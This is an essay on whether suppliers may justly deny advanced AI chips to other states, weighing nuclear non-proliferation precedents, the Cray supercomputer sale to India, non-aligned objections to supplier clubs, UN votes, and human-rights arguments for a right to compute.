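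The risk of catastrophe rises with the number of holders of a dangerous system. Suppose each holder has a 1% chance every year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the rest. With n holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five holders and nearly 40% for fifty.

The 1% figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, objects to assuming independence in forecasts of nuclear war, because the Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders in 1962 and war became less likely in 1963. Holders of advanced AI could likewise learn from one another's accidents, but they could also make one another reckless. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an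 AI race would accept a risk above 10% of losing control rather than fall behind. Two holders racing each other could therefore be more dangerous than twenty who are not racing.

The two arguments for denial conflict. The rivalry argument favours a supplier that stays ahead, but a supplier that hurries to stay ahead is one of the main sources of catastrophic risk. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and oppose an American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence, partly because they expect rivals to sabotage any such project. Among great powers, they rely on that threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They would deny chips mainly to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, which is a far shorter list than any the United States has used. They are not entirely consistent, since their example of smuggling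 is a shipment diverted from Singapore to China.

### Chips as enriched uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues propose compute security, which aims to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". A government that wants a nuclear bomb needs scientists, a design and fissile material. Knowledge is hard to contain, so other governments focus on controlling the fissile material, which is scarce and which inspectors can measure.

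They give several reasons for thinking that compute plays the same part in AI. More compute reliably makes models better. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests, and a trend that has held while compute grew by fifteen orders of magnitude. Leading developers spend most of their money on compute, and only a few companies can make the chips. Chips are also physical objects, unlike algorithms, which a person can memorize and take elsewhere.

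The proposed controls are drawn from nuclear practice. A seller would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare the racks with the declared inventory, helped by cameras that reveal tampering. Owners would have to prove that they had taken obsolete chips out of use.

Engineers can also build controls into chips, which they cannot do with uranium. A chip could measure how long signals take to arrive from several known points and calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. It could also stop working unless it received a new cryptographic permission at regular intervals.

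The comparison is weakest on how long the control lasts. CNAS estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months. On that trend, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take 1,250 in two years and about 160 in four. The amount of uranium in a bomb does not shrink like this. A chip limit that keeps a dangerous ability out of reach this year may therefore fail to do so later. The leader's advantage can last longer, because the leader benefits from the same savings and has more chips.

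So the rivalry argument supports denying chips better than the catastrophic-risk argument does, although the uranium comparison suggests the opposite. Denial mostly delays the catastrophic risk, but the delay could still be very valuable if governments used it to stockpile vaccines and repair their waterworks. Besides denying chips, Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to build in safeguards against misuse and to guard the weights of their models, since a thief with a finished model needs far less compute than its developer did.

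AI Frontiers starts from the same worry about who can train hazardous models but suggests that American companies rent out chips located in the United States or closely allied countries, where they can vet customers and stop prohibited training runs. An excluded state could then use the chips without possessing them.

### Nye's defence of an unequal rule

Nobody has yet given an excluded state a reason to accept a rule that leaves others with more. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who ran non-proliferation policy in the Carter administration, addressed this problem for nuclear weapons in "NPT: The Logic of Inequality" (*Foreign Policy*, 1985). In a 2005 column in the *Taipei Times*, he set out the conditions under which he would defend inequality.

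Nye compares the unequal nuclear order with the two available ways to make states equal, which are to have all of them disarm or to let all of them arm. If all disarm, some may cheat, and the successful cheats will probably be secretive dictatorships. If all may arm, accidents become more likely, crises harder to manage and theft by terrorists easier. A country without the bomb can be safer under the unequal rule than under either alternative, because its neighbours go without the bomb too. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), he says that many states adhere to the treaty for this practical reason, and want inspectors to watch their neighbours.

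In his view, a state cannot object to this on grounds of sovereignty. It might be entitled to run a risk that fell only on its own people, but the risk of nuclear war also falls on others, who are entitled to refuse it.

Nye does not give the holders a free hand. In the Taipei Times column, he imagines countries accepting unequal possession if the holders

- keep the weapons for self-defence;
- take special steps to make their use less likely;
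- use them to help preserve the independence of all states and not to build an empire;
- reduce their arsenals as political conditions allow.

He thought the NPT came close to this. Others are more critical of the states that hold nuclear weapons. Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, finds most arguments for acquiring the bomb badly flawed, but thinks many existing arsenals fail the same standards and their owners are obliged to work towards disarmament. The scholar William Walker, quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus, describes the original justification for these arsenals as a "temporary trust". *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a reply to Nye's later work, argues that today's nuclear powers cannot meet his conditions for just deterrence.

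Chip suppliers would have trouble with each of the four. Keeping chips from a group that would use them to design a pathogen is plainly defensive. But when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed the policy on sales to China in January 2026, it still cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". Superiority counts as self-defence only if a country cannot be safe without it, and every great power can claim that it is in that position.

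The condition of special care would bind the suppliers' own AI developers. The Carter administration set a good precedent when it decided not to open a partly finished plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, that would have extracted plutonium from spent fuel. Nye explains in the 1987 interview that officials thought they could hardly persuade others to forgo plutonium while using it themselves. A chip supplier might similarly forbid its companies to hand AI research over entirely to AI systems, a step that Hendrycks and colleagues expect would probably end in loss of control. A supplier that took that step while denying chips to others for the sake of safety would fail Nye's test.

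CNAS hopes to use compute to draw "swing states" closer to the United States, which is hard to reconcile with respect for every state's independence. It also wants to turn the present lead into a lasting one, so it foresees no end to the inequality. The catastrophic-risk argument, by contrast, has a natural end point, because restrictions could loosen once defences had caught up with a given danger.

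Even if a supplier met all four conditions, the nuclear comparison would be difficult to apply, because a state without AI chips gives up ordinary economic growth, while Nye's non-nuclear state gives up something it can mostly do without. He says, for example, that the plutonium plant at Tokaimura, over which Japan quarrelled with the Carter administration, made a trivial contribution to the country's energy.

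Brazil may also get less in return. Keeping advanced chips from terrorists makes Brazil safer, but keeping them from Brazilian banks does so only if the banks' chips would otherwise reach terrorists. Nye's reasoning is therefore a stronger argument for asking Brazil to guard and account for its chips than for refusing to sell them. It supports refusal best for frontier training, where an accident in Brazil could harm Brazilians along with everyone else.

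### Does refusing to sell wrong anyone?

An excluded government may object that nobody authorised the suppliers to decide how much computing it needs. Defenders can answer that nobody needs authority to decline a sale. On the usual account, coercing someone means threatening to make them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A company that refuses to sell doesn't do this, because it leaves the customer where it was. Wanting chips also doesn't create a claim to them, since engineers in California and Taiwan would then have a duty to work for any government that placed an order.

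This is a good reply for a supplier that withholds its own goods from a buyer who can go elsewhere. It is much weaker when the supplier also stops others from selling, as the United States does through the foreign direct product rule. Quartz (2026) reports that the licence requirement applies to firms headquartered in China, and to their subsidiaries, in every destination outside the United States.

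Suppose a Taiwanese foundry wants to sell chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, and the United States forbids the sale. Beyond withholding its own goods, the United States is threatening the foundry with penalties for dealing with a willing customer, which is coercion by the defenders' own definition.

Sellers can attach conditions, and if the foundry had agreed to them before buying American tools, defenders could convincingly say that it had accepted this. Japan had signed an agreement that gave the United States a say over Tokaimura, which is why the two governments had to negotiate about it. But the 2022 chip controls also covered factories that had installed their American tools years earlier, and a condition added after the sale is closer to an order.

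The Carter administration used a different method, sharing intelligence, to stop a third party's sale. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium and insisted it was for civilian use. In 1977 Nye showed a French official intelligence that Pakistan was trying to build a weapon. He recalls the official replying that, if this was true, France would have to change its position. Nye denies that American pressure was responsible, though he is describing his own success. On his account, France still made its own decision about its exports, and changed it after learning more. The United States was less gentle with South Korea and Taiwan, telling both that American protection depended on their not developing nuclear weapons.

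Chips that need periodic permission to run would make the defenders' reply even harder to sustain. If a supplier stopped renewing the permission, a hospital could lose the use of machines it had already paid for. That would make the hospital worse off, whereas refusing to sell to it in the first place would not have.

Nye's claim that third parties may reject risks imposed on them gives defenders of denial a better justification for stopping other people's sales. If a Taiwanese sale would help someone build a biological weapon, the United States may try to prevent it for the same reason that Brazil or Indonesia may. But this justification requires evidence of a danger to third parties. A supplier's wish to stay ahead of China would not justify stopping other people's sales, even if it gave that supplier good reason to withhold its own chips.

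## The non-aligned case against supplier clubs

To accept a refusal on security grounds, an excluded state has to trust the supplier's judgement about what is dangerous. Non-aligned governments have withheld that trust since the 1960s, first over nuclear technology and later over computers. They make four charges against supplier clubs:

- outsiders have no voice in the rules they must follow;
- members act as a cartel to keep their own advantage;
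- members sort states by political alignment and not by conduct, which critics call apartheid;
- members break treaty promises about peaceful uses.

Critics usually treat these objections as one, but each calls for a different remedy. For example, a club could open its meetings to outsiders and still protect its members' industries.

### Where the charges come from

The Non-Aligned Movement has complained at one summit after another that its members lack a say in non-proliferation arrangements. At Havana in 2006, its leaders declared that these arrangements should be "transparent and open to participation by all States", and they wanted all states to negotiate them. States that joined the NPT accepted the safeguards written into it, but suppliers did not consult buyers about the NSG's 1978 guidelines. As Hibbs explains, the guidelines went further than the treaty. They required buyers to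 guard their material physically and accept limits on resale, and they restricted sales of technology for enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that can yield material for a bomb.

Critics who call the NSG a cartel usually mean that the states which already have a technology decide who else may get it. The group doesn't fit the usual sense of the word well, an agreement to sell less at a higher price, because its members compete for reactor contracts and it sets no prices. A writer in South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, calls the NSG "a cartel of 48 countries" that supplies only the like-minded. The writer thinks a state that wants civilian nuclear technology should be able to apply to the UN or the IAEA, which nearly every country has joined and which could use uniform criteria. But the writer's practical proposal is new NSG membership criteria under which Pakistan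 would qualify, and these would do little for Kenya. The Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, made the charge more broadly at its 2023 summit in Havana, when it rejected "technological monopolies".

Indian diplomats introduced the word "apartheid" to the debate over nuclear controls. In 1967, during the NPT negotiations, the Indian ambassador V. C. Trivedi told the disarmament committee in Geneva that states without the bomb could tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons, but not an "atomic apartheid" in their peaceful development. Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, applied the word to the weapons themselves in "Against Nuclear Apartheid" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1998). Writing after India's nuclear tests that May, he asked why deterrence should be good for the West and bad for India. Trivedi's version is the one that matters for AI chips, because he was willing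 to concede the weapons and objected to unequal treatment in peaceful technology.

Pakistani writers have since used the word to criticize India's special treatment. A commentary in Pakistan's Daily Times urges the NSG to move "beyond a nuclear apartheid approach" and to accept or reject the Indian and Pakistani applications together. The comparison with apartheid is unfair in one respect, because a state can join the NPT, whereas nobody can change race. It is fairer when a club treats two states outside the NPT differently, as the NSG did when it exempted only India in 2008.

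The non-aligned states' charge that suppliers have broken their promises rests on three treaties. SIPRI (2024) points out that the language on peaceful exchange in Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recurs in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. None of the three obliges a state to transfer anything, and all set conditions that the importer must meet first. The non-aligned states therefore have trouble proving a breach, though they have complained for decades that trade restrictions make the right to peaceful exchange meaningless. Members of the Group of 77 add that bodies such as the IAEA divide their resources unevenly between helping states use the technology and policing it.

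A state under suspicion can make the same argument. Hibbs notes that Iran has defended its nuclear programme since 2003 by citing Article IV and the disarmament article, and that the Non-Aligned Movement, to which most NPT parties belong, now directly challenges American leadership on non-proliferation. Other governments had relied on Article IV long before Iran did. Iran's use of it explains why suppliers are suspicious of their complaint, but does not invalidate it.

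### India's supercomputer

The closest precedent for AI chips began in the mid-1980s, when India asked to buy an American supercomputer, the Cray X-MP/24, mainly to predict the monsoon. Many Indian farmers depended on rain and could use a forecast several days ahead to decide when to sow. A forecasting program divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and calculates, in steps of a few minutes, how air, heat and moisture move between them. A finer grid gives a better forecast but needs much more computing.

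A program that simulates a nuclear explosion performs similar calculations for a smaller and far hotter object. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and refused to sign the NPT. American defence officials feared that India would use the Cray to design weapons or break codes, and that the Soviet Union, its main arms supplier, would gain access too. India had signed an agreement with Washington in 1984 on protecting sensitive technology, but the two governments kept negotiating until 1987, when the Reagan administration offered a smaller model, the X-MP/14, with one processor instead of two. India accepted it, along with limits on who could use it and for what, and installed it at a new forecasting centre in New Delhi.

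The United States sold India a weaker supercomputer with conditions attached, though Indians often remember this as a flat refusal. India had little choice about the terms because Japan, the only other country making comparable machines, coordinated its export controls with Washington, from 1991 under a formal arrangement. For a few years the two governments were in effect a supplier club for supercomputers.

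India also decided to build its own supercomputers. In 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in Pune and gave its director, the engineer Vijay Bhatkar, three years to produce a machine. His team finished the first, PARAM 8000, in 1991. A Cray relied on one or a few very fast processors, whereas PARAM split each calculation among many cheap ones. These were transputers, which the British company Inmos had designed to work in groups and sold on the open market. India's main nuclear laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, built a parallel computer with Intel processors at about the same time.

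In India, PARAM became a symbol of how denial makes a country self-reliant. The history is less encouraging for a state that is refused AI chips today. The forecasting centre went on using Cray machines through the 1990s, partly because engineers found it hard to divide programs written for one fast processor among many slow ones. In 1988, Bhatkar's team could get round the controls by ordering parts from Britain, but only because the controls covered finished supercomputers and not ordinary processors. The current rules cover the processors themselves, so a country refused Nvidia's chips would have to make its own or persuade China to supply some.

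The case does bear out one of Trivedi's worries. The forecasters, who were not under suspicion, got a slower machine after a long delay, while the nuclear laboratory that worried the Americans found another way to get its computing.

### The computer tiers of the 1990s

In October 1995, President Clinton announced a general rule to replace much of this case-by-case bargaining. It took effect in January 1996. Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), adjusted for the length of the numbers a machine handled, which is the same principle behind TPP. They then sorted countries into four tiers.

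| Tier in 1996 | Examples | Fastest computer a buyer could import without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | no limit |
| 2 | South Korea, Poland, Brazil, most of South-East Asia | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | India, Pakistan, Israel, China, Russia | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Cuba | almost nothing |

The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 resembles the 1996 rule, and both left Poland and Israel outside the top group. But the 1996 limits applied to each machine, while the Diffusion Rule put a quota on the whole country. Under the 1996 rule, an Indian bank could buy as many 6,000-MTOPS computers as it could pay for without using up anyone else's allowance. That rule also gave civilian buyers in the third tier, such as a hospital in Mumbai, better terms than military buyers, such as a missile laboratory.

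The limits also loosened quickly. After American computers turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories, Congress tried to slow the loosening in 1997 by making exporters notify the government before they shipped anything above 2,000 MTOPS to the third tier. Ordinary business computers soon passed that speed. Officials concluded that they could not control a product that manufacturers were selling by the thousand, and by 2002 the government had raised the third tier's licence limit to 190,000 MTOPS, about 27 times the civilian limit of 1996.

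Countries could also move up. In July 1999, the Clinton administration promoted the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Brazil to the first tier. The three European countries had joined NATO that March, and Brazil had joined the NPT the previous September. A critic could cite the European promotions as proof that Washington rewarded alignment, and an American official could respond that Brazil had changed its conduct. India, which had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and stayed outside the NPT, remained in the third tier.

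### China's resolutions on peaceful uses

China took the non-aligned complaint to the UN General Assembly in 2021, in a resolution called "Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security". The Assembly has adopted it four times, most recently in December 2026. Much of the wording followed the Non-Aligned Movement's earlier language. The 2022 version expressed concern that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist, and held that control regimes should be open to all states. The movement had made both points in nearly the same words at Havana in 2006, so its members could easily support the text, whatever they thought of China's reasons for offering it.

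According to SIPRI, the 2024 version was harsher about suppliers and milder about the clubs. It described undue restrictions as "increasing", where the earlier version had said only that they persisted, and added a reference to "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". It also described non-proliferation arrangements as a means of imposing these measures. But it dropped the demand that the clubs be open to everyone and called only for them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". It encouraged states to draw up guiding principles but did not specify who should write them or what they should cover.

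Support grew from 78 votes in 2021 to 94 in 2022 and 105 in 2024, the first of the three totals to exceed half of the UN's 193 members. Fifteen states that had not voted in favour in 2022 did so in 2024. Of these, Liberia and Nauru had voted against; Botswana, Brazil, Colombia, Madagascar, the Maldives, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Seychelles had abstained; and Azerbaijan, Cabo Verde, Comoros, Guinea, Somalia and Zambia had not voted. China lost four supporters: Côte d'Ivoire abstained, and the Central African Republic, El Salvador and Papua New Guinea registered no vote. Eight of the net gain of eleven votes came from states that changed their position, and three from changes in who voted.

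Brazil's switch is the most telling because Brazil was the outgoing chair of both the NSG and the missile technology club, so it cannot have been protesting its exclusion from them. Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa also belong to at least one club and have backed every version SIPRI examined. India abstained, although its diplomats had done more than anyone to frame the complaint. By then it had joined three of the four main clubs, all except the NSG. Argentina went from abstaining in 2022 to voting against.

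The First Committee of the General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved the fourth version on 31 October 2026, and the full Assembly adopted it on 4 December (both dates Beijing time). According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, reported in Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), the text calls on states to balance development with security, strengthen the UN's role and avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (Wan and Cao, 2026) reports that after the adoption the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, connected the text to AI, spoke of a widening technological gap between North and South, and accused other countries of abusing export controls to build a technological "iron curtain". He said the vote in favour was high again but gave no number, so it isn't clear whether support grew again.

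### The suppliers' reply

Western governments answer that the clubs provide public goods. Any government can copy their control lists and guidelines, and many receive training. An exporter is also more willing to sell a sensitive machine to a country whose customs officers can stop it from being resold. The governments cite studies that find a positive correlation between adopting export controls and trading in high technology and dual-use goods.

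That correlation is weak evidence. Countries that already trade in advanced goods have more reason to adopt controls, and richer countries find it easier to do both. The correlation also concerns states that adopt controls, while the complaint comes from states subject to them. SIPRI's own assessment, which is more useful, is that supply-side restrictions are one obstacle among many to peaceful transfers, and that sanctions often matter more than the clubs' controls. If so, the resolutions are partly aimed at the wrong institutions. SIPRI also criticises the 2024 debate for dwelling on how many licences governments issue and refuse, from which the delegates learned little about why particular transfers fail.

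The suppliers also answer that the resolutions are really about China. The United States had restricted exports of advanced semiconductors, chipmaking equipment and quantum computers to China, and some Western delegations suggested more or less openly in 2024 that this had motivated the text. They also blamed China's policy of military-civil fusion, which directs civilian advances to the armed forces and makes it hard to treat any Chinese buyer as purely civilian. China's conduct supports their suspicion. It belongs to the NSG, continues to take part in its work, and restricts its own exports of rare earths, which other countries need to make magnets and electronics.

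But Botswana may have a grievance whatever China's motives are. SIPRI concludes that the sponsors drew on wider discontent among developing states, perhaps more over national controls and sanctions by the United States and the European Union than over the clubs. The clubs have also begun to respond to this discontent. Argentina and Brazil, as chairs of the NSG, spoke of balancing security against states' "technological and industrial development", and their South African successor promised special consideration for developing countries.

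A government gives up very little by voting for the resolution, and many that voted for it, or abstained, run export control systems based on the clubs' lists. SIPRI found few signs that the resolutions had hurt the clubs' work. Russia's invasion of Ukraine did far more damage, because Russia can block decisions in three of them. The votes are therefore good evidence that many states dislike how suppliers use their power, but not that those states will stop cooperating. SIPRI worries about the longer term, when emerging economies might grow less willing to adopt the clubs' standards.

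### The charges applied to AI

Governments have applied these arguments to AI with few changes. In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The same month in Rio de Janeiro, the leaders of BRICS, the bloc founded by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance centred on the UN and for rules that meet the needs of the Global South. But BRICS is not united in practice, and one member, the United Arab Emirates, had negotiated an enormous chip deal with Washington two months earlier.

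Russia made a similar case in November 2026 with a draft resolution on AI governance in the Assembly's Second Committee, which covers economic affairs. Aleshin (2026) reports in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ* that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, argued that AI must not be the monopoly of chosen states or companies. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful part in creating AI and setting its rules. The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.

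That was less than half of the states taking part, and several raised doubts that had little to do with chips. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the European Union thought the draft prejudged a separate UN process, and that Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, had mainly procedural objections. Zambia, which had come to support China's resolution in 2024, abstained because nobody had secured funding for poor countries to attend the next UN dialogue on AI.

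Critics often support the charge of exclusion with a finding by the UN's advisory body on AI that 118 of the 193 member states had no part in any of seven leading AI governance initiatives (repeated in Mills 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*). Those initiatives produced principles and declarations, and none of them rations chips. Far fewer governments wrote the chip rules, and one government wrote most of them.

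Writers from excluded states have gone further than the diplomats. In *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, a Pakistani magazine essay, Ahmad (2026) compares American offers of AI technology with President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology under supervision. Ahmad writes that, in Pakistan's experience, nuclear knowledge "was never really shared. It was leased", and Washington could end the lease. Ahmad cites the Pressler Amendment, an American law that cut off aid in 1990 when the president could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Pakistan was building one, so this history is stronger evidence that suppliers withdraw access than that they do so without cause.

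Ahmad's stronger example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department briefly barred foreign nationals from two frontier AI models. Universities and companies abroad were already using the models and had done nothing to provoke the ban. The episode also weakens the idea that a country without chips can safely rent AI from someone else's data centre, because the supplier's government can cut off that access too.

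*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli 2026), published by a research institute in Abu Dhabi, offers a more theoretical version of the case. It draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued in 2019 that a state controlling a hub of the world economy can watch what passes through it and cut others off. Ereli thinks compute provides both powers. Export licences give the United States the power to cut others off, and the reports on chips abroad that the November 2026 rule requires from American companies would seem to give it some of the power to watch. Ereli also ranks China beside the United States at the top of the hierarchy, which makes it harder for China to claim to speak for those at the bottom. For the poorest countries, he considers unreliable electricity and lack of capital bigger obstacles than regulation. On that view, states such as Brazil and Malaysia,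 which have the electricity and the money, have a stronger grievance against the chip rules than states that could not run the chips.

### Which charges gain force

The strongest support for the cartel charge is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear suppliers who kept enrichment to themselves protected one industry, and a country could grow rich without it. Suppliers who keep the best chips gain an advantage over foreign competitors in every business that uses AI, from banking to drug design. Ahmad quotes the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which sets the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The US government has also taken a share of the revenue from some chip sales to China, first 15% and later 25%. This is closer to the economist's idea of a cartel than anything the NSG has done, although a single government is more precisely a monopolist.

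The complaint about voice also becomes stronger, because people have a greater claim to be heard when more is at stake for them. A cap on compute affects many more people than a refused centrifuge does, so more people are entitled to an explanation, and fewer of the decisions are technical ones that specialists could settle among themselves. Brazil, South Africa, Kazakhstan and China are among the 48 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but none of them has a comparable role in American decisions about chips.

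The apartheid charge applies to AI chips much as it did to earlier exports, because whether a supplier treats like cases alike does not depend on what it sells, although a mistake about AI chips harms the buyer more. But a suspected state now has less chance of dispelling suspicion, because there is no AI treaty for it to join. In the 1990s, Brazil could join the NPT and cite that as a change of conduct.

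The charge of broken promises is weaker for compute, because no supplier ever promised it to anyone. The treaties that SIPRI lists concern nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and their clauses on peaceful exchange cover the materials and knowledge related to those weapons. China's resolutions refer to a right to benefit from science and technology in general, and its foreign ministry now applies them to AI. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind member states, and the states that control the chips have mostly voted against China's.

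## The case from human rights and international law

Most governments have accepted a right to development and a right to benefit from science. These broad rights might cover access to compute, though suppliers never promised it to anyone. Most governments have also joined the World Trade Organization, whose rules limit how a country may restrict its exports.

### The right to development

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development on 4 December 1986, by 146 votes to 1. The United States voted against it, and Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Israel, Japan, Sweden, the United Kingdom and West Germany abstained. The Declaration makes development an inalienable right of "every human person and all peoples" and gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to it. A government refused a chip licence could call the refusal such an obstacle.

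An excluded state would have trouble basing a legal claim to compute on the United Nations' *Declaration on the Right to Development*, because the Declaration, like other General Assembly resolutions, isn't binding. An introductory note to the Declaration on the UN's legal website acknowledges that states and scholars still disagree about the right's content and legal status, and that developing countries disagree about this among themselves.

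Developing countries have therefore been trying since 2018 to turn the Declaration into a treaty. A UN working group under Zamir Akram, a Pakistani diplomat, finished the text in 2023 (Akram, 2023, *Draft international covenant on the right to development*), and the Human Rights Council sent it to the General Assembly. Mussi (2026) considers the draft more than a political manifesto because it would impose general and specific duties on the states that joined. In November 2024 an Assembly committee approved a resolution that took note of the draft, by 129 votes to 25 with 30 abstentions. Third World Network reported that Cuba, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, conceded that the negotiations would be complex. Tadeg (2025), in *The prospect of an international binding treaty on the right to development*, thinks the UN is closer than ever to adopting it.

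The General Assembly had still not adopted the covenant on the right to development when governments met in September 2026 to mark the Declaration's fortieth anniversary. China's representative called for progress on the covenant and, in the same speech, for opposition to unilateral sanctions, according to *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development* (Zhang, 2026). Even if the Assembly adopts the covenant, it will bind only the states that ratify it, and the United States, the main supplier of AI chips, was the only state to vote against the Declaration.

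### The right to benefit from science

The right to science has a firmer legal basis. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the General Assembly adopted in 1948, includes a right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". According to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026), Latin American delegates championed the clause because they thought economic development depended on access to science. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) made the right treaty law, and more than 170 states have joined the covenant.

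For decades hardly anyone used the right to benefit from scientific progress, which is part of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The Treatment Action Group (2020), a health campaign, noted that scholars called it "the forgotten human right". *General comment No. 25* (2020), by the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, is the first detailed interpretation. The committee's independent experts monitor the Covenant, and their comments don't bind states, but courts and governments often rely on them.

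The committee interpreted the right broadly. It counted material products such as vaccines and technological instruments among the benefits of science, and said everyone should have equal access to them, above all when they need them to enjoy other rights such as health or food. It also said people have a right to take part in science. The English text of Article 27 uses the word "share", but the French, Spanish and Russian texts use words that mean "participate". The committee named AI among the technologies whose benefits states should spread and whose risks they should reduce.

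The committee wanted richer states to pay for research and training in poorer ones, and to let them have the results at prices they can afford. It also held that states have duties to people beyond their borders, and gave examples involving patent agreements, votes in international organisations and the conduct of multinational companies. It did not discuss export controls, but one of the core obligations it listed closely fits them. States should develop scientific cooperation without restricting the movement of people, goods and knowledge, unless the Covenant's rules on limitations justify the restriction.

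### How UN bodies and scholars have applied these rights to AI

UN human rights experts have worried mostly about people who are subject to AI, and much less about people who cannot get it. In *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, her report to the General Assembly as special rapporteur on cultural rights, Xanthaki (2025) objects that people keep hailing AI as transformational while putting off the measures that would make it comply with human rights. She wants states to set limits on companies that use AI for profit. In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a report on AI focused on due diligence, meaning continuous checks for harm. According to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*, the report calls for governments to refrain from or prohibit uses whose risks cannot be reduced enough.

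The question of access has come up mainly under the right to development. The UN Human Rights Council (2026) scheduled a debate for 14 September on a study of AI and cultural rights by its expert body on the right to development. The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up in Geneva, submitted *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) for the study. The centre fears that countries without the infrastructure or skills for AI will fall further behind, and asks for technology transfer without "restrictive end-use requirements" that hold back local adaptation.

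That request complicates the buyers' case. A supplier worried about misuse can refuse to sell, or sell on condition that the buyer uses the chips only for agreed purposes. If buyers reject both, the supplier can do little except trust them or turn them away. The South Centre may mean only conditions whose sole purpose is to keep a local industry weak, and if so, its point is a good one.

Scholars have been more willing than UN officials to ask whether there is a right to AI itself. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) raises the possibility that some AI models will become so basic that denying people access to them would violate human rights, as others have argued about electricity and the internet. But it recommends caution, because inventing new rights can weaken existing ones. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) goes further and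 proposes a legal right of access. However, it is concerned with companies that might restrict free access to save energy, and the right it proposes is to what AI produces, which people could have even if there were no advanced chips in their country.

### The argument for a right to compute

A lawyer for an excluded state could build the following argument from these texts:

1. Everyone has a right to share in scientific progress and its applications.
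2. AI is one of those applications.
3. In many countries, people cannot benefit properly from AI unless hospitals, universities and companies there can obtain chips.
4. A state must not interfere with the right without good reason, even when the people affected live abroad.
5. Refusing an export licence, or forbidding someone else's sale, interferes with the right.
6. So a supplier state must let the chips go unless it can justify stopping them.

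The first two steps are fairly secure, at least for states that have joined the Covenant. Difficulties arise when a government relies on them, because human rights belong to people, and a government that wants 50,000 chips may intend to use those chips against its own citizens. During the UN debate on the right to development, one delegation quoted by Global Policy Forum insisted that the individual is the beneficiary of the right.

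A government denied chips can argue that it is buying them on its citizens' behalf, as governments often do with vaccines. A patient whose hospital cannot read scans quickly enough has a complaint, whoever placed the order. But this argument supports a sale only as far as citizens would benefit, so it supports selling to the hospital but not to a police force that wants to track dissidents. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who favour wide sharing of AI's benefits, would also restrict AI that helps authoritarian states watch their people. A rights argument therefore allows a supplier to ask who will use the chips.

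The third step is weaker, because people can use a model that runs abroad. Some useful systems also need very little compute. The South Centre describes systems for tuberculosis screening in India and maternal care on remote Pacific islands that run on everyday devices, often without broadband. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that most ordinary uses of AI are not yet necessary for human rights, though they expect this to change if AI becomes as pervasive as electricity.

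An excluded state can object to relying on rented foreign compute for two reasons. Foreign access can end overnight, as the American ban of June 2026 showed. Renting also makes it harder to satisfy the right to take part in science, as the committee interprets it. A university that wants to train a model on its own country's languages or diseases needs a good deal of compute, and may be unwilling or legally unable to send patients' records abroad. These objections show that somebody has to guarantee access to compute. Local chips are one way to do that, but neither objection shows that the chips must be in the country.

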